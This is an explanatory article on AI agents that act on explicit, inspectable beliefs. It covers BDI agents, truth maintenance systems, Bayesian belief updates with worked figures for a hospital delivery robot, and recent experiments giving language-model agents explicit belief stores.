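# Building AI systems that reason from explicit beliefs and explain their actions by them

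## How a system can be said to act on beliefs

A belief-based agent is a computer program, sometimes one that controls a robot, that keeps a record of what it takes to be true about its surroundings and uses that record to choose what to do. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built such programs since the 1980s. The best-known kind is the BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent, which has beliefs about the world, desires (goals it should bring about) and intentions (plans it has committed to). Because people can read the beliefs, the record can also help explain why the agent acted as it did.

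Saying that a machine acts on beliefs doesn't imply that it is conscious. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, explains that for a programmer, beliefs are "just some way of representing the state of the world". The representation can be the value of a single variable, a database or a set of logical formulas, and what matters is how the program uses it.

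### Once round the loop

Imagine a robot that carries medicines around a hospital. On its way to a ward, it nears a corridor where liquid may have spilled. It can drive on, take a detour, or stop and ask a human operator.

A sensor picks up a bright reflection from a patch of floor ahead. This is an observation, meaning a reading or message from outside the system that has not yet been interpreted. A nurse's typed message about a dropped jug would be an observation too. The program then interprets the reading and records that there is liquid on the corridor floor. That entry is a belief. The record already holds other beliefs, such as how the building is laid out, when the ward expects its medicines, and that the detour is open. The system's belief state is everything it believes at one moment.

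The program then deliberates, comparing candidate actions in light of its beliefs and goals. Driving on is quickest, but the wheels may slip. The detour takes longer. Asking an operator takes up the operator's attention, and the robot blocks the corridor while it waits. Suppose the program chooses the detour. The robot turns, its sensors deliver new readings, and the loop of observing, updating, deliberating and acting starts again. If the sensors show a bed blocking the detour, the program deletes the belief that the detour is open and has to choose again.

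*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) presents this loop as a program of a few lines. On each pass, the program lists the options that recent events have opened up, selects some, adds them to its intentions, carries out a step, takes in new events, and drops any goals it has achieved or can no longer achieve.

Georgeff and colleagues give three reasons for a system to keep a record of its beliefs instead of just reacting to each reading as it arrives, as a simpler robot could. The world changes, so the system has to remember past events. It senses only what is near it, so it has to remember what is out of range. Working everything out again from raw readings also takes time that it may not have. Once the delivery robot turns away from the corridor, its sensors no longer pick up the wet patch, and without a stored belief it could plan its return trip through the spill. Rao and Georgeff's example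 system, which schedules aircraft landings, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It receives wind measurements only from some aircraft, at some times and in some places, so no single reading gives it the wind field.

### Observation, belief and fact

The bright reflection, the entry in the record and the actual state of the floor are separate things, and they may not match. The reflection may come from fresh polish, in which case the robot believes that the floor is wet when it is dry. Or a thin film of water may give off no reflection, and the robot drives onto it believing the floor to be dry. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true "if and only if the world is the way it ...", and nothing inside the program can guarantee that.

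This is why the designers of BDI agents speak of belief where other computer scientists speak of knowledge. Rao and Georgeff require only that beliefs give information on the likely state of the environment. A program may rely on assumptions about how accurate its sensors are or how fast conditions change, and these assumptions are sometimes wrong in practice. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) also separates belief from fact in its formal vocabulary for describing agents, with one category for the state of the world, which holds regardless of any agent, and another for agents' beliefs about it.

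A false belief can still justify an action. The robot that avoided the polished floor chose sensibly given what it believed, and it had a reasonable basis for the belief, since bright patches on hospital floors are often wet. "It took the detour because it believed the floor was wet" remains a correct explanation even after someone finds the floor dry. We explain people's actions in the same way. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, a review of the field (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of a boy who opened a window because he believed that someone was outside. We can accept this explanation without knowing whether anyone was there.

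A belief can also be true but poorly grounded. Suppose the robot believes the floor is wet only because nobody deleted yesterday's warning, and this morning somebody happens to spill a drink on the same spot. An investigator therefore has to find out whether the belief produced the action, whether the system had good grounds for the belief, and whether the belief was true. The repair depends on the answers. If the floor was dry but the robot's choice was sound given its belief, that suggests a fault in the sensor or in the rule that turns reflections into beliefs about liquid. The part of the program that compares routes may need no change.

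False beliefs deserve this attention because one false belief can affect many decisions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes beliefs as "fixed points in deliberation", meaning that someone who believes it is raining treats this as true wherever it is relevant. A robot that mistakes a reflection for water, and so believes the corridor is wet, may reroute its current delivery and the next six, and warn other robots.

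### Where the idea came from

The "intention" in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. His *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) argues that intending something is more than having the right desires and beliefs, as many philosophers had held. "We are planning creatures", he wrote, and we settle in advance on things to do later, sometimes by picking one of several options that we find equally attractive. A man can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, even if he knows he cannot do both, but he cannot rationally intend to do both. His intentions have to be consistent with each other and with his beliefs because he uses them to coordinate what he does over time.

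Bratman (1987) developed this into a full theory, in which intentions are elements of partial plans. For example, a person decides to go somewhere and decides how to get there later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the theory also holds that we are disposed to keep our intentions rather than repeatedly reconsider them.

This appealed to people who build machines because it saves computation. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, start from the observation that thinking takes time, during which the world may change and undermine the assumptions behind it. An agent that weighed every possible action at every moment would never keep up. In their design, existing plans filter the options, so that the agent normally deliberates only about those compatible with what it already intends and believes. A separate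 mechanism lets certain events through the filter, because the agent's knowledge is limited and its plans will sometimes be wrong. Once the delivery robot has committed to the detour, it should not recompute its route at every doorway, but it should do so if a fire alarm sounds.

Working software had appeared by then. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) described the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which they developed at SRI International, a research institute. (They thank Bratman, among others, for discussions.) PRS had a database of current beliefs, a set of goals, a library of procedures and a stack of the procedures in progress, which served as its intentions. The user supplied some of the beliefs, typically about things that do not change, such as the structure of a machine. Others were observations the system recorded as it ran, or conclusions it drew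 from them. A new belief could trigger a procedure by itself, so the system could drop one task for a more urgent one.

Georgeff and Lansky tested PRS on a robot called Flakey, which played an astronaut's assistant on an imaginary space station. Flakey planned a path to a room, navigated there through hallways and round corners, steered past obstacles, and stopped when its way was completely blocked. As it moved, it kept updating its location in its database. When someone typed in a simulated fault in one of the station's jets, it interrupted its task and began to diagnose the fault. In their scenario, the robot also fetches a wrench or, if it cannot find it, explains why to the astronaut. The results they list cover driving and diagnosis but not this explanation, which is better read as an early statement of the aim than as something the trial established.

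In 1995, Rao and Georgeff reported that a BDI system for air traffic management was on trial at Sydney airport. It ran alongside the existing operation on live radar data, with as many as seventy or eighty agents at once. In 1996, Anand Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a logic-based programming language meant to clarify how working systems like PRS relate to the formal theories of belief and intention. A plan in AgentSpeak specifies the event that triggers it, the steps to carry out, and a context condition, which is what the agent must believe before it may use the plan. The delivery robot could have one plan for reaching the ward when it believes the corridor is dry, and another for when it believes the corridor is wet and the detour is open. An extended form of the language is still used, mainly through an interpreter called Jason.

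The philosophy and the software are easier to separate than this history suggests. In the panel discussion by Georgeff and colleagues, Martha Pollack points out that one can reject Bratman's claim about how intentions focus reasoning and still find it useful to describe programs by their beliefs, desires and intentions. In PRS, the programmer decides how the three affect one another.

### What counts as a belief

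For the purpose of explaining a system's actions, an entry counts as a belief if the system stores it, people can inspect it, and it changes what the system does. Each condition rules something out. A bumper switch that cuts a robot's motor on contact changes what the robot does, but it stores nothing about the world. A line in a log file that the program never reads can be inspected, but it does not affect any choice. The numbers inside a trained neural network are stored and strongly affect what the system does, but a person cannot simply read off what they represent.

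Philosophers disagree about whether belief requires a stored representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes the two main positions. Representationalists think that belief requires a stored representation that is ready for use in inference and choice. The encyclopedia's example is a robot that has the chemical formula for water in its memory and uses it when asked what water consists of. Dispositionalists attribute beliefs on the basis of patterns of behaviour. They would say that an alien who became a tax lawyer and followed football had beliefs about tax deadlines and field goals, whatever was going on in his head. The BDI agent fits the representationalist account, with the added requirement that people can inspect its representations.

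That demand is a design choice. Rao and Georgeff concede that a system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not store them in separate data structures. They keep the structures separate because this helps the system communicate with people, and because they expect it to make the system easier to build, maintain and verify. Their evidence is limited, but the reported effect is large. When developers of an air-combat simulator replaced FORTRAN rules with BDI plans, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day. The designers reported this result themselves, and it concerns plans, so it supports readable structure in general more than readable beliefs.

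To keep their system fast, Rao and Georgeff limited its readable beliefs to simple statements about the present. The delivery robot could believe that the east corridor is wet, but it could not believe that either the east or the west corridor is wet, or record that one was more likely to be wet than the other. Giving beliefs probabilities removes some of these limits.

An agent built on a language model is harder to describe in these terms. A language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text. To make an agent of it, programmers supply instructions and observations as text, let the model write what to do next, and have other software carry it out. If such an agent controlled the delivery robot, it might write that the floor looks wet and that a detour would be safer. This sentence is stored and anyone can read it, but it may not be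 what produced the choice, since the reasoning a model writes out can differ from what drives its answer. The activity inside the network, together with all the text it has received, drives the answer, and no part of that activity is labelled "wet floor". So the agent may well have beliefs in the dispositionalist's sense, but most of them remain implicit.

In 2021 Sado and colleagues wrote that systems based on deep neural networks lack the ability to explain their decisions to others. Language models now produce fluent reasons for anything they do, so the difficulty is now whether those are the real reasons. A designer can also give a language model an explicit belief store to consult. Zuppiroli and colleagues experimented with a combination of this general kind, pairing language models with their formal vocabulary of beliefs, desires and intentions. An entry in such a store is a belief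 of the agent only to the extent that changing it would change what the agent does.

### What people can ask of it

A nurse whose medicines arrive late may ask the delivery robot four questions. The first is "Why did you do X?", and the robot can answer that it believed the corridor was wet and had the goal of avoiding slips. The second is "Why not F?", where F is an action it did not take, such as driving on. It can answer that driving on would have met the delivery time but risked a slip. The third is "Why do you believe that?", and the answer is that a bright reflection usually means liquid. The fourth is "What did you observe?", and the answer is a reflection from one patch of floor, shortly before the turn. These questions lead from the action to the belief and then to the observation, and the nurse may find something to dispute at each step. For example, she may know that the cleaners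 polished the floor that morning, which could explain the reflection.

Others have drawn up longer lists. Sado and colleagues describe a robot that is debriefed after an exploration task and should report the alternatives it considered, what it did and why, and how events departed from its plan. Zuppiroli and colleagues list eighteen questions they want to be able to answer using their vocabulary, including which beliefs, desires and intentions an agent held at a specific point in time. By the time the nurse asks, the robot may have learned that the floor is dry, and an answer based on its present beliefs would make the detour look senseless. The system therefore has to keep a decision record, which stores its observations, beliefs, options and choice from when it made the decision.

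Users can expect three things from the system before it calls in a person. It blocks unsafe choices before they become actions (protection), lets people correct its beliefs and goals (control), and can report which beliefs and goals led to a choice (explanation). All three depend on the same store of beliefs, so mistakes in it can undermine any of them. For example, a rule against driving onto wet floors will not stop a robot that believes the floor is dry.

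## Turning observations into beliefs that can be traced

A camera gives the delivery robot a stream of brightness values, none of which means "spill". Developers have to decide which facts about the hospital the program will represent, write the code that turns readings into those facts, and have the program record how it derived each one. Without that record, the robot can report that it believed the floor was wet but cannot explain why.

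### Choosing what to represent

In *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Rakow (2023) considers a self-driving car that approaches a pedestrian crossing. The car has to slow down if people want to cross, regardless of how many there are or what colour their shirts are. If the car should also save time, the size of the group matters, because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour may be quicker. What a system needs to represent therefore depends on its goals. Rakow defines a combination of observations, stored knowledge and possible beliefs as relevant if the designer could not remove any of it without making the system less successful.

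For the delivery robot, this test keeps the state of the floor, the position of the wet patch and whether the detour is open, but drops the colour of the liquid. A hospital that wants explanations also has to store details such as the time of a reading and the camera that took it. These may not affect today's route, but nobody can trace the belief without them.

### From readings to statements

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate program, called an abstraction engine, that converts sensor readings into beliefs. In the paper's satellite controller, a sensor delivers numbers, such as a thruster fuel pressure of 65.3, while the decision-making part works with statements, such as "a thruster is broken". When the pressure falls below 1, the engine adds the belief that the thruster is broken, and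 the decision-making part switches to another fuel line. The engine withdraws the belief if the pressure rises above 1 again. Similarly, in a simulated car, the engine adds the belief that there is a car ahead when the gap falls below 200 yards.

A threshold discards information. With a threshold of 1, pressures of 0.01 and 0.99 produce the same belief while 1.01 produces the opposite one, so a reading that hovers around 1 makes the belief flicker. Dennis and colleagues found that a program may not handle such rapid changes correctly. They used a model checker, which tries every combination of inputs within limits the user sets, and found cases that simulation and hardware tests had missed. In one, a thruster broke again just after the satellite had repaired it. In another, information about a break arrived after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre. Dennis and colleagues added plans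 to cover these cases. A designer can also reduce the flicker itself by using two thresholds, for example adding the belief below 1 and withdrawing it only above 2.

The conversion is easy to trace because it takes only a few lines of readable code. Dennis and colleagues could list every belief the engine might pass on just by reading its code. An investigator can also find the line that produced "broken" and compare it with the stored pressure. Tracing is harder if the delivery robot recognises spills with a trained neural network, as a modern robot probably would. The investigator can then trace the belief only to the image, the network's report and any error rates its makers have measured for such reports.

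### Rules and the closed-world assumption

Once the program holds some statements, it can use rules to derive others. The delivery robot holds "the corridor floor is wet" and "wheels may slip on a wet floor", so it derives that its wheels may slip in the corridor.

Dennis and colleagues give a riskier example, a simulated rescue robot that searches a grid of squares for a person buried in rubble. If the robot is in a square and its sensors do not detect anyone, it records the square as empty. The robot has a further rule for concluding that the whole area is empty, which applies when it believes every square on its map is empty. It may then leave.

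Both steps turn a lack of information into a belief. The rule for the whole area depends on the closed-world assumption, under which a program treats a statement as false if it can neither find it in its record nor derive it. Programmers like this assumption because it saves a lot of writing. A hospital can list the three corridors closed today, and the robot will treat all the others as open. This is sound as long as somebody keeps the list complete.

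Gaps in the list can produce absurd results. If the rescue robot's map lacks a square, the rule doesn't cover that square, and the robot may leave somebody behind in it. If the map contains no squares, the robot immediately concludes that the area is empty, because there are no squares left to check. A faulty sensor can also mislead the robot, which records a square as empty whenever the sensor misses a person there. Dennis and colleagues had to assume that the sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still in order to prove that the robot would find the person, rather than just believe it had searched everywhere.

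The delivery robot runs the same risk whenever it has no record of a spill in the west corridor. Its camera may have recently shown a dry floor there, or no robot may have passed since yesterday. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats the corridor as dry in both cases. A better record would mark the corridor as wet, dry or unknown and include the time of the last observation. The robot could then explain more accurately whether it took the corridor because "the floor was dry at 09:10" or because "there was no report of a spill". A nurse would rightly give these reasons different weight.

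### How much one report is worth

So far a statement has been either in the record or absent from it. But spill detectors make mistakes, and the program can allow for them by giving each belief a probability. Bayes' rule is the formula for changing that probability when a report arrives:

P(spill | report) = P(report | spill) × P(spill) ÷ [P(report | spill) × P(spill) + P(report | no spill) × P(no spill)]

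The vertical bar means "given". P(spill) is the prior, the probability before the report. Suppose that the corridor has a spill on 5% of trips, so the prior is 0.05. If there is a spill, the detector reports one with probability 0.9. If there is no spill, it still reports one with probability 0.1. After one report, the robot's belief in a spill should be

(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 0.32.

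Out of 1,000 trips, there is a spill on 50, and the detector reports 45 of them. The floor is dry on the other 950, and the detector gives a false alarm on 95 of those. Only 45 of the 140 reports are right, so the probability that a report is correct is about 0.32, though many people would expect something closer to 0.9. Spills are rare enough that false alarms outnumber correct reports, even with a fairly good detector.

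Further reports are easier to handle with odds. The prior odds of a spill are 1 to 19. A report is nine times as likely with a spill as without one (0.9 against 0.1), so each independent report multiplies the odds by nine. An all-clear from this detector divides them by nine.

| What the robot has received | Odds of a spill | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 19 | 0.05 |
| One report of a spill | 9 to 19 | 0.32 |
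| Two independent reports | 81 to 19 | 0.81 |
| Two reports through one smeared lens | 9 to 19 | 0.32 |
| One report and one independent all-clear | 1 to 19 | 0.05 |

Two reports are independent if, once we know whether there is a spill, one report gives no further clue to the other. Separate detectors looking from different angles might come close. Two readings a second apart through one smeared lens do not. Whatever set off the detector the first time, whether water or the smear, is still there a second later and sets it off again. The second report would have come with or without a spill, so it leaves the odds alone, and 0.32 is right. A program that multiplied by nine anyway would reach 0.81, and after ten such readings it would be almost certain of a spill on a dry floor. (The false-alarm rate of 0.1 already allows for an occasional smear. If an inspection showed that this smear would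 have set off the detector over any floor, the first report would be worthless too and the belief would return to 0.05.)

The floor can also change between readings, so a full Bayes filter first works out how the situation may have changed since the last reading, then applies Bayes' rule to the new one. If cleaners mop up half of all spills within an hour, a belief of 0.81 should drop to about 0.41 an hour later, ignoring new spills, even if no sensor has looked at the corridor again. The first step is easy to leave out. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) acknowledge in *Belief-State Engine* that the algorithm in an earlier version of their paper omitted it and therefore gave wrong probabilities whenever the situation could change.

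### Plain statements or probabilities

A robot can use both. *REBA* (Sridharan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that fetches objects in an office building, and explains its design as a conversation between a logician and a statistician. The logician reasons about rooms using general knowledge, such as that books are usually in the library, so the robot should look there first. The statistician divides the library into small cells and allows for the robot moving wrongly or the camera missing the book. If a thorough search finds nothing, the statistician accepts a small risk of error and reports that the book is not in the library. The logician then concludes that it was never there and picks the next most likely place.

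Plain statements work better for general rules with exceptions, and when nobody has the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. For example, "books are usually in the library" is a default, so the robot assumes a book is there until it learns otherwise. Statements are also easier for people to read and dispute.

Probabilities work better than plain statements when sensors have known error rates, when several weak pieces of evidence need combining, or when one kind of mistake does much more harm than another. A delivery robot limited to plain statements would have to record the floor as either wet or dry after one report. If it recorded "dry" because that was more likely, it would discard the information that there was a one-in-three chance of a spill. However, probabilities can require much more computation. Twenty corridors that may each be wet or dry make over a million combinations, and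 if the corridors affect one another, the program cannot treat them one at a time. Sridharan and colleagues reduce the computation by giving the statistician only the part of the building that matters for the current step.

At some point, the system has to turn probabilities into statements. In REBA, the logician treats highly likely statements as certain, with 0.9 as the example cut-off. At that cut-off, two independent spill reports (0.81) would not be enough, but three (0.97) would. Any such cut-off lets errors accumulate. If ten independent statements each have a probability of 0.91, all ten pass, but the chance that all ten are true is only 0.39. The logician must therefore be able to retract statements. Sridharan and colleagues warn that if the logic does not allow this, one wrong commitment can cause a failure the robot cannot recover from.

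### Keeping the origin of each belief

To retract a belief properly, a program has to know what else depends on it. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that tracks these dependencies by storing each belief with one or more justifications, which are lists of the other entries the belief rests on. A justification can also require that some entry be absent. For example, a bright patch may justify believing that the floor is wet as long as there is no record of recent polishing. This still relies on the closed-world assumption, but the assumption is now written in the justification, where people can see and challenge it.

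This is a small justification network for the delivery robot. Each belief rests on the entries indented beneath it.

```
B2  The wheels may slip in the corridor
├── R2  Wheels may slip on a wet floor        (rule)
└── B1  The corridor floor is wet
    ├── O1  Bright patch on floor, 09:14      (observation, front camera)
    ├── R1  A bright patch means liquid       (rule)
    └── A1  No recent polishing               (assumption: none on record)
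```

Suppose a nurse asks why the robot believes the floor is wet. The program finds B1 and reads out the entries one level below it: the front camera registered a bright patch at 09:14, a bright patch means liquid, and there is no record of recent polishing. If the nurse had asked about slipping, the answer would have started one level higher, and further questions would have led down to the same three entries. Every chain ends in an observation, a rule or an assumption that a person can check.

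If the nurse replies that the cleaners polished the floor that morning, assumption A1 fails and B1 loses its support, so the program withdraws B1 and then B2. The observation stays, because the camera did register a bright patch. If a colleague had also typed a message about a dropped jug, B1 would have a second justification, and the program would keep it even after the nurse's reply. A program that stored only the statement "the floor is wet" could not distinguish these two situations.

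When beliefs contradict each other, Doyle's system also follows their justifications back to the underlying assumptions and gives up one of them. It works with a single set of assumptions at a time. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) instead labels every belief with each set of assumptions under which it would hold. "The floor is wet" might carry two labels, "no recent polishing" and "the message about the jug is accurate". The program can then compare several views of the situation. When it finds that a set leads to a contradiction, it rules out that set and every larger set containing it, but the number of sets can grow very quickly.

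Probabilities need the same record-keeping, because nobody can tell from 0.81 alone how it was calculated. The robot should store the prior of 0.05, the two reports, the factor of nine for each, and the assumption that the reports were independent. If a technician later discovers that both came through one smeared lens, the program can withdraw the independence assumption and recalculate the probability as 0.32. Without this record, it would have to keep a figure it has reason to distrust or discard everything it had learned about the corridor.

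### Where a language-model agent keeps its beliefs

Most agents built on language models keep no such record. Their beliefs stay implicit in the model and in the growing history of what the agent has seen and done, which the model reads at each step. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that two histories can contain the same evidence in a different order or different words. Bayes' rule then gives the same probabilities for both, but the model may still act differently because it responds to the wording. Long histories also take a lot of computation to process, and when they exceed the model's limit, the software has to cut or summarise them. Anyone who wants to know why the agent believes something has only the entire history to consult. Three research groups tried alternatives in 2026.

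The simplest form of explicit belief is a short text. In *PABU*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work from a summary with no probabilities and five fixed parts: the user's request, the stage the task has reached, the actions already tried at that stage, the actions now available, and a few saved observations. At each step, the model decides whether to save the latest observation, records the task's progress, and then chooses an action.

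Jiang and colleagues tested PABU (progress-aware belief update) on eight kinds of task from AgentGym, a collection that includes household chores, simple science experiments and word puzzles. PABU completed 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 65.4% for ATLAS, the best earlier system, and 60.8% for AgentEvol. Both earlier systems read their full histories, and all three learned from the same collection of example runs. Jiang and colleagues report a relative improvement of 23.9% over ATLAS, which is 15.6 percentage points. PABU also needed fewer steps than AgentEvol, averaging 9.5 against 13.0. On two of the eight kinds of task, however, it did much worse than ATLAS, with 35% against 60% and 75% against 90%.

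PABU differs from those systems in both its training method and its summary, so the overall scores don't isolate the summary's contribution. A further experiment measured the two separately on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. A model that read its full history and learned from the original examples completed 48.5% of tasks. Better training examples raised this by 36 points to 84.5%, and replacing the full history with the short summary added another 5.5 points, for 90.0%. The summary also halved the text the model had to read, although the model wrote about 70% more. The summary is useful, but it contributes much less than the headline figure suggests. Because the model drops most observations from its summary, a designer who wants to trace beliefs still has to log the observations elsewhere.

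Chattopadhayay and Halder go further by moving belief updates out of the language model and into a separate program, the Belief-State Engine. It applies the two-step Bayes filter and gives the model only the resulting probabilities, not the history. For each step, it logs the probabilities before the update, the action and observation, and the probabilities afterwards, which is close to the record that the delivery robot needs.

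They tested it on a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening deducts 1 point and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe loses 6.5 points on average. After two sounds that agree, the chance of choosing correctly is 0.97, and opening gains about 6.7 points on average. A second piece of evidence is therefore worth having, as it was with the two spill reports.

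With the engine, the agent chose the safe door in 38 of 40 episodes. An agent that saw only the latest sound and one that wrote its own summary of its beliefs in ordinary language each succeeded in 32. Both always opened a door on their first turn, while the agent with the engine listened 1.45 times on average before opening one. In another run, Chattopadhayay and Halder stopped the engine from updating on what the agent heard, so the probabilities stayed at fifty-fifty. The agent then kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 episodes, which shows that the stored belief affected what it did.

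The evidence that the engine improved the agent's decisions is weaker. When Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the normal version again for 25 episodes, it succeeded in 21, or 84%, hardly better than the 80% success rate of agents without the engine. They had planned to compare it with an agent that reads its full history, the design most people use, but their budget ran out. They used gpt-4o, a language model from 2024. On a larger task, a simulated attack on a network of six machines with 64 possible situations, the agent that wrote its own summary had the highest average score, but the margins of error overlap so much that the three agents cannot be ranked.

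Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, keep the language model's history and add a belief store that the model can query. In ALFWorld, for example, the agent can query the store for an egg's likely location and get a list of places with probabilities, without using up a move. The researchers tested this in three text games with three language models and two styles of prompting. They compared the basic agent with one that could consult beliefs, one whose moves a second program checked in advance to see if they were possible, and one with both aids. Having both aids helped in every case. The results are plotted as curves with no table of scores, so the gain is hard to quantify.

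In one of their examples, the agent had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. Without the belief store, it searched the fridge, countertops, shelves, cabinets, drawers and stove, and used up its 30 moves. With the store, it learned at the start that the egg could be in any of seven places, each with probability 0.14. After it had searched five of them without success, the store assigned 0.50 to each of the remaining two. The agent found the egg in the garbage can, an unlikely place, and finished in 20 moves.

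But Kumar and colleagues had also built the game's rules about where eggs can appear into the belief store, and the basic agent lacked those rules. Some of the benefit must come from that extra knowledge rather than from writing beliefs down. They also tested a plain memory of past observations, which did worse than the belief store, but that memory lacked the list of possible places too. In a more informative comparison, they changed the game so that some places were much more likely than others. They gave one agent the possible places with their probabilities and another the same places without them. Both had similar success, but the agent with probabilities finished its tasks in fewer moves.

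The strongest of the three models, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, could already complete most tasks in two of the games, and the beliefs saved it only a few moves there. They helped substantially in the third game, where it still struggled. Together with the results for PABU and the Belief-State Engine, this suggests that explicit beliefs improve decisions when the beliefs are accurate and the model finds the task hard. All the tests took place in small artificial worlds. In the two worlds that involved probabilities, the designers also supplied a correct account of how the world worked, which nobody can do for a hospital.

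Decisions are harder to trace if the model can bypass the belief store. In one of Kumar and colleagues' science tasks, an agent had to grow an orange plant and was told in its instructions that there were seeds in the bathroom. The belief store did not reflect this and gave six rooms the same probability, 0.17. The agent went straight to the bathroom and cited the instructions in its written reasoning. That was sensible, but anyone who consulted only the belief store would not find the reason for the choice. Chattopadhayay and Halder avoid this by hiding the history from the model. This makes decisions easier to trace, but the model cannot use a helpful hint unless the engine can represent it.

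## Choosing among candidate actions

Once the delivery robot has beliefs about the corridor, it must choose an action. Its designers can write plans in advance and have the program pick one whose conditions match its beliefs, as in a BDI agent. Or they can have the program estimate the resources each action would use and choose the one that uses the least. The method limits what a truthful explanation can cite. If the program only matched conditions, the explanation can't cite a comparison of resources, because the program never made one.

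### One cycle of a BDI agent

Suppose the programmer gives the robot four plans, written roughly as in AgentSpeak:

```
+!reach_ward  : corridor(dry)                <- drive(corridor).
+!reach_ward  : corridor(wet) & detour(open) <- drive(detour).
+!reach_ward  : corridor(wet)                <- ask(operator).
+battery(low) : true                         <- drive(charger).
```

The event that triggers the plan comes before the colon, and here it is either a new goal (marked with an exclamation mark) or a new belief. The context condition is between the colon and the arrow, and the action comes last. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) describes such plans as recipes that are reasonable ways to reach a goal when the agent believes the condition. The programmer decides what is reasonable, and the agent doesn't re-examine that judgement.

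A cycle starts when an event arrives, such as the goal of reaching the ward. The program collects the relevant plans, which are those whose trigger matches the event. This leaves out the charging plan. It then tests the context conditions of the other three against its beliefs. The robot believes that the corridor is wet and the detour is open, so it can't use the plan for a dry corridor, but both the detour plan and the operator plan are applicable. A selection function then picks one. Jason's default is to pick the applicable plan that the programmer wrote first, so the robot commits to the detour and starts to carry it out.

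If a nurse asks why the robot didn't call the operator, the true answer is that the plan for calling the operator came later in the file. The programmer may have had a good reason for that order, but the program has no record of it.

Programs differ in how much they do in each cycle. Jason handles one event and carries out one action, according to *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016), so an urgent event may have to wait unless the programmer changes how the program selects events. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) describes a design that handles all current events and advances all current plans together. This leaves fewer arbitrary choices, which makes the program easier to check.

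Under the formal rules in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011), the program discards an event if no plan for it is applicable. If the delivery robot records the corridor as "unknown", as the previous section recommended, none of its three plans for reaching the ward is applicable, and it drops the goal. A programmer who adds a third value to a belief therefore also has to add a plan for that value.

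### Keeping or dropping a commitment

Once the robot has committed to the detour, it keeps going until it has a reason to stop, such as somebody else having already achieved the goal. The algorithm in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) checks for this at the start of every cycle. If the robot learns that a nurse has already brought the medicines to the ward, it abandons the trip.

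In *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Gomez, Sridharan and Riley (2019) give the example of a robot that has to move two books from an office to the library, one at a time. If it sees the second book in the library after delivering the first, it should not go back to the office. A robot could catch all such cases by reasoning about everything it observes, but in a complex building this takes too much computation. Their program works out which observations matter for the current action and goal, and continues with a plan only if the plan will still achieve the goal. They report that this made the robot more reliable and reduced computation.

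Reconsidering a plan too often or too rarely makes an agent less efficient. Suppose the delivery robot needs three seconds to compare routes. Doing this at each of forty doorways adds two minutes to every trip and usually produces the same answer. If the robot never reconsiders its route, it may drive most of the way to a door that another robot reported blocked several minutes earlier.

Researchers have studied this trade-off in Tileworld, a simulation of a robot in an environment that changes unpredictably. *Introducing the Tileworld* presents it as a test bed in which experimenters can adjust both the robot and its surroundings. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version to compare "bold" agents, which finish a plan before they reconsider, with "cautious" ones, which reconsider before every step. Bold agents did better when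 the world changed slowly but worse when it changed fast. A hospital might therefore want its robots to be bolder at night than during visiting hours. An agent's performance also depended on how much it knew and how reliably its actions worked.

A program can also wait to reconsider until a belief that its current task depends on changes. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) describes such a method, which tracks dependencies much as a truth maintenance system does. The method outperformed a less cautious one in a fast-changing simulation of air combat. With this method, the delivery robot would deliberate again if it learned that a bed was blocking the detour, but not if the lights in the ward went out. However, if a lift came back into service, the robot would miss the quicker route, because its detour plan never depended on the lift.

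A commitment can also be the real reason for a choice, because existing commitments filter the options. If the robot has already committed to collecting blood samples along the detour, it may never consider the corridor. In that case, it avoided the corridor because of that commitment, regardless of what it believed about the floor.

### Choosing by expected cost

The four plans treat the corridor as either wet or dry. After one spill report, however, the robot gives a spill a probability of 0.32, and to use that number it has to know how bad each outcome would be. Suppose that driving through a spill costs 100 minutes, which covers recovering and cleaning the robot and sending the medicines again. The detour costs 10 minutes, whatever the state of the floor. Driving on over a dry floor costs nothing extra. (The robot could also ask an operator, but the cost of that option belongs to a later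 section.)

The expected cost of an action is the average of its possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is the probability of a spill, then

expected cost of driving on = *p* × 100 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 100*p* minutes,

and the detour always costs 10. The two are equal when 100*p* = 10, so the tipping point is *p* = 0.10.

| What the robot has received | Probability of a spill | Driving on (minutes) | Detour (minutes) | Choice |
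|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.05 | 5 | 10 | Drive on |
| One report of a spill | 0.32 | 32 | 10 | Detour |
| Two independent reports | 0.81 | 81 | 10 | Detour |

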